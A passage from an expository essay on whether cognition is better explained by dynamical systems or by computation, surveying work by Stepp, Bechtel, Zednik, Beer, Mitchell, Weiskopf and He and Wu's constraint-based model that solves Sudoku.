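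The same smell can therefore lead to opposite responses, depending on the creature's recent history. The differential equations show how the neurons get from one cluster to the next and how long this takes. The finite-state machine shows what the creature has to keep track of to eat the right food, so neither description makes the other redundant.

Neuroscientists have described real brains in a similar way. In 2013 Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys watching coloured, moving dots. A cue told the monkeys whether to judge the colour or the direction of movement. Both kinds of information reached the prefrontal cortex whatever the cue. An artificial network that the researchers trained on the same task suggested how the monkeys might have used only the relevant kind. In the network, activity moved along a line of nearly stable states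 as evidence built up, and the cue determined which kind of evidence could move it. The researchers described this process as computation and explained it in terms of states, attractors and trajectories.

### Laws and mechanisms

Even if both descriptions are true, the two sides may disagree about what makes a description an explanation. Astronomers explain an eclipse by deriving it from general laws and the earlier positions of the sun, moon and earth. Biologists usually explain how a heart pumps blood by describing a mechanism: its parts, what each part does and how they work together.

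Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, hold that dynamical explanations resemble laws and do not propose mechanisms. The finger equation predicts what people will do, including in untested conditions. With small changes, it also describes how two people coordinate their movements and how people produce speech. Stepp and colleagues think a good explanation unifies different phenomena under one model in this way.

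They apply the same approach to daily biological rhythms. Many organisms prepare for dawn before it comes, which suggests that they contain a clock that represents the time of day. Stepp and colleagues offer an alternative in which one system drives another:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = g(y) + k\,(x - y_\tau)$$

Here x is the cycle of light and dark, y is the organism's rhythm, k is the strength of the light's influence, and y_τ is the value that y had a time τ earlier. In the simplest case, f and g are the same rule, and y can run exactly τ ahead of x. When it does, y_τ equals x, so the last term is zero and y follows only its own rule. Stepp and colleagues also produced anticipation in simulations where the two systems followed different rules, and so concluded that an organism can anticipate something without containing a model of it.

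This could help explain how people get ready for the next beat of a song. It is less useful for the cup, which slips without a regular pattern. A computational theorist could also say that y is a prediction of x, since y takes values that x has not yet reached.

William Bechtel, a philosopher of science, prefers to explain daily rhythms by their mechanism. In fruit flies, a gene leads to the production of a protein that gradually switches the gene off. As the protein breaks down, the gene becomes active again. This explains why mutations in the gene change the rhythm, which the equations for x and y do not explain. But the equations could also apply to plants and bacteria with different chemistry. Stepp and colleagues offer their philosophy as a supplement to Bechtel's, for researchers whose models his leaves out. They do not ask anyone to stop looking for mechanisms.

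Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, agrees that the finger equation works like a law, but sees a weakness in this. All the equation's variables describe the movement itself, so it does not explain why fingers obey it or when they would stop. But Zednik argues that other dynamical models do describe mechanisms. In the field model of infants' reaching, for example, Zednik treats the three sources of input as operations within a mechanism, and notes that Thelen and colleagues hoped to find where in the brain such a field might be.

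His other example is a simulated creature with 14 neurons that Beer described in 2003. It catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds, moving from side to side beneath each object before it does either. To explain this scanning, Beer divided the system into the creature's brain and body, which turn what it senses into movement, and its surroundings, where each movement changes what it senses next. He then showed that the combined effects of four neurons roughly account for how the brain responds at each position.

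Brain, body and surroundings continuously influence one another here, as in dynamical accounts, yet Beer could still divide them into parts with different roles. Looking for components can therefore be reasonable even when they interact strongly, but studying each one only in isolation would be a mistake, because the scanning arises from the loop between them.

### Structure, change and time

Dynamicists usually emphasise how a system changes, while computational theorists usually emphasise the structure of what it knows. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in 1998 that each approach needs the other. She compared the dispute with one in evolutionary biology. Natural selection explains how organisms change but not all the constraints on their forms, while theories of biological form do not explain how those forms can change so much.

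Mitchell pointed out that dynamical models of decision-making often use quantities such as attention and preference without explaining what they consist of. Tuller's model of "say" and "stay" has the same gap. Computational models may describe a person's concepts in detail without explaining how those concepts arose. Mitchell thought that progress would come from studying how information processing can emerge in systems with no central control.

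Weiskopf (2004), in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, rejects two versions of van Gelder and Robert Port's time-based argument for dynamical accounts. They argued that cognitive processes always unfold in real time, whereas a Turing machine has only an order of steps.

In one version of the argument, a person's cognitive state changes at every instant, so a model with separate steps must leave most states out. Weiskopf replies that the body changes at every instant but the mind may not. For example, chemicals drift across the gaps between neurons while a person keeps having the same thought. A player also doesn't need a separate mental state for each position of a ball, as long as they can tell the positions apart well enough to catch it.

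On the other version, whether a process succeeds depends partly on how long it takes, and symbolic models don't specify that time. Weiskopf answers that a theorist can add a duration for each basic operation and check it against other tasks and measurements of neurons. Dynamicists object that such durations are merely chosen to fit the data. But Busemeyer and Townsend also chose a duration to fit people's behaviour in their decision field theory, one of van Gelder's favourite dynamical models. This duration, h, is the time a person takes to compare one pair of possible consequences before turning to the next. If a decision takes 20 comparisons, it lasts 0.2 seconds when h is 10 milliseconds and one second when h is 50.

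Weiskopf thinks the real disagreement is about what psychologists should explain. Many computational theorists believe that the same mental process could run in neurons or silicon at very different speeds, so they treat timing as a detail of the physical implementation. Many dynamicists want to know exactly how a particular infant's arm moves and how this changes from week to week. Weiskopf worries that equations tailored to one infant would be little better than "mathematical biography".

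This warning is fair, but an explanation of speed has to account for timing. A theorist who identifies only the operations that lead to the catch has not explained how someone completes them in a quarter of a second.

### Replacing the computer metaphor

Beer has long doubted that the general dispute can be settled. In 1998 he replied to van Gelder that both kinds of mathematics are so flexible that no experiment could show which kind of system a person is. Researchers can, however, compare how much each approach helps them understand a particular behaviour. The mathematics of dynamics alone is too weak to be a theory, as is "computation" in its widest sense, so his *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* combines dynamics with more specific ideas about bodies, surroundings and nervous systems.

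Others do want one kind of explanation to give way to the other. In 2022 Damian Kelty-Stephen, Paul Cisek and colleagues argued that researchers have taken the comparison between brains and computers as far as it can go and should look for another metaphor. Their worry is reasonable, because a metaphor can affect which experiments people think of doing. Someone who thinks of the brain as a computer may expect it to take in information, then decide, then prepare a movement. But deciding and preparing evidently overlap. In 2005 Cisek and John Kalaska found that neurons in a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, can signal two possible reaches at once while the monkey waits to learn which one is correct.

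A computational model can also keep two reaches active until one wins, as the two-percept network does with its percepts, so the finding counts against a fixed series of stages rather than against information processing. The critics proposed several different replacements and have not yet offered a single rival that others could test. In *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, a web page, a researcher trained in nonlinear dynamics welcomes dynamical models of the mind but criticises the belief that they are incompatible with traditional ones.

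### One theory with two limits

He and Wu (2026), in *The Lagrangian Brain*, try to derive connectionist and symbolic models from a single set of dynamical equations. They propose that everything a brain circuit knows or wants acts on it as a constraint. Each constraint k pushes back against the circuit's state x with a strength λ_k, which cannot fall below zero. Leaving out a term that makes the push fade, the strength changes according to

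$$\tau_k\frac{d\lambda_k}{dt} = c_k(x)$$

where c_k is positive when the state breaks the constraint, and τ_k sets how slowly the push responds. Suppose a neuron's input would drive its activity to 3, a constraint limits the activity to 1, and the activity settles at 3 − λ. If λ stays fixed at 1, the activity settles at 2 and breaks the limit. If λ keeps growing until the neuron obeys, it reaches 2 and the activity comes to rest at 1. If λ adjusts instantly, the activity never exceeds the limit at all.

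With fixed pushes, the circuit is a connectionist network like Hopfield's, which settles into a low-energy state but may violate some constraints. With instant pushes, it follows the rigid rules of a symbolic system and needs a separate search procedure to get from one solution to another. He and Wu believe brains lie between these extremes. If the pushes grow gradually, they drive the circuit out of bad states, so it searches for a solution without a separate procedure. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai's solver escapes bad states in much the same way.

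He and Wu built a machine on this principle and let it learn the rules of Sudoku from 1,000 solved puzzles. It solved all 422,786 puzzles in a very hard test set, although 27 of them needed extra time. Without the growing pushes, it solved none of a sample of 1,000. The machine is both dynamical and computational, because it changes its state by dynamical rules and satisfies constraints that have a definite meaning.

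It also takes time to settle. In the sample, the typical puzzle took about 47,000 updates of single squares, or 580 passes through the grid. If a brain needed 10 milliseconds for each pass, settling would take almost six seconds. Catching a cup may be much easier than solving a hard Sudoku, but the theory doesn't show that it is. The brain's constraints include limits set by the body and evidence from the surroundings, but what settles is the state of a brain circuit. A dynamicist who thinks brain, body and world settle together would say this leaves out most of the system.

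Testing He and Wu's predictions could provide evidence that brains use the same method, which the method's success at solving puzzles does not. For example, they predict that certain inhibitory neurons stay silent until the activity they receive reaches a fixed level, and then hold it at that level however strongly other inputs drive the circuit.
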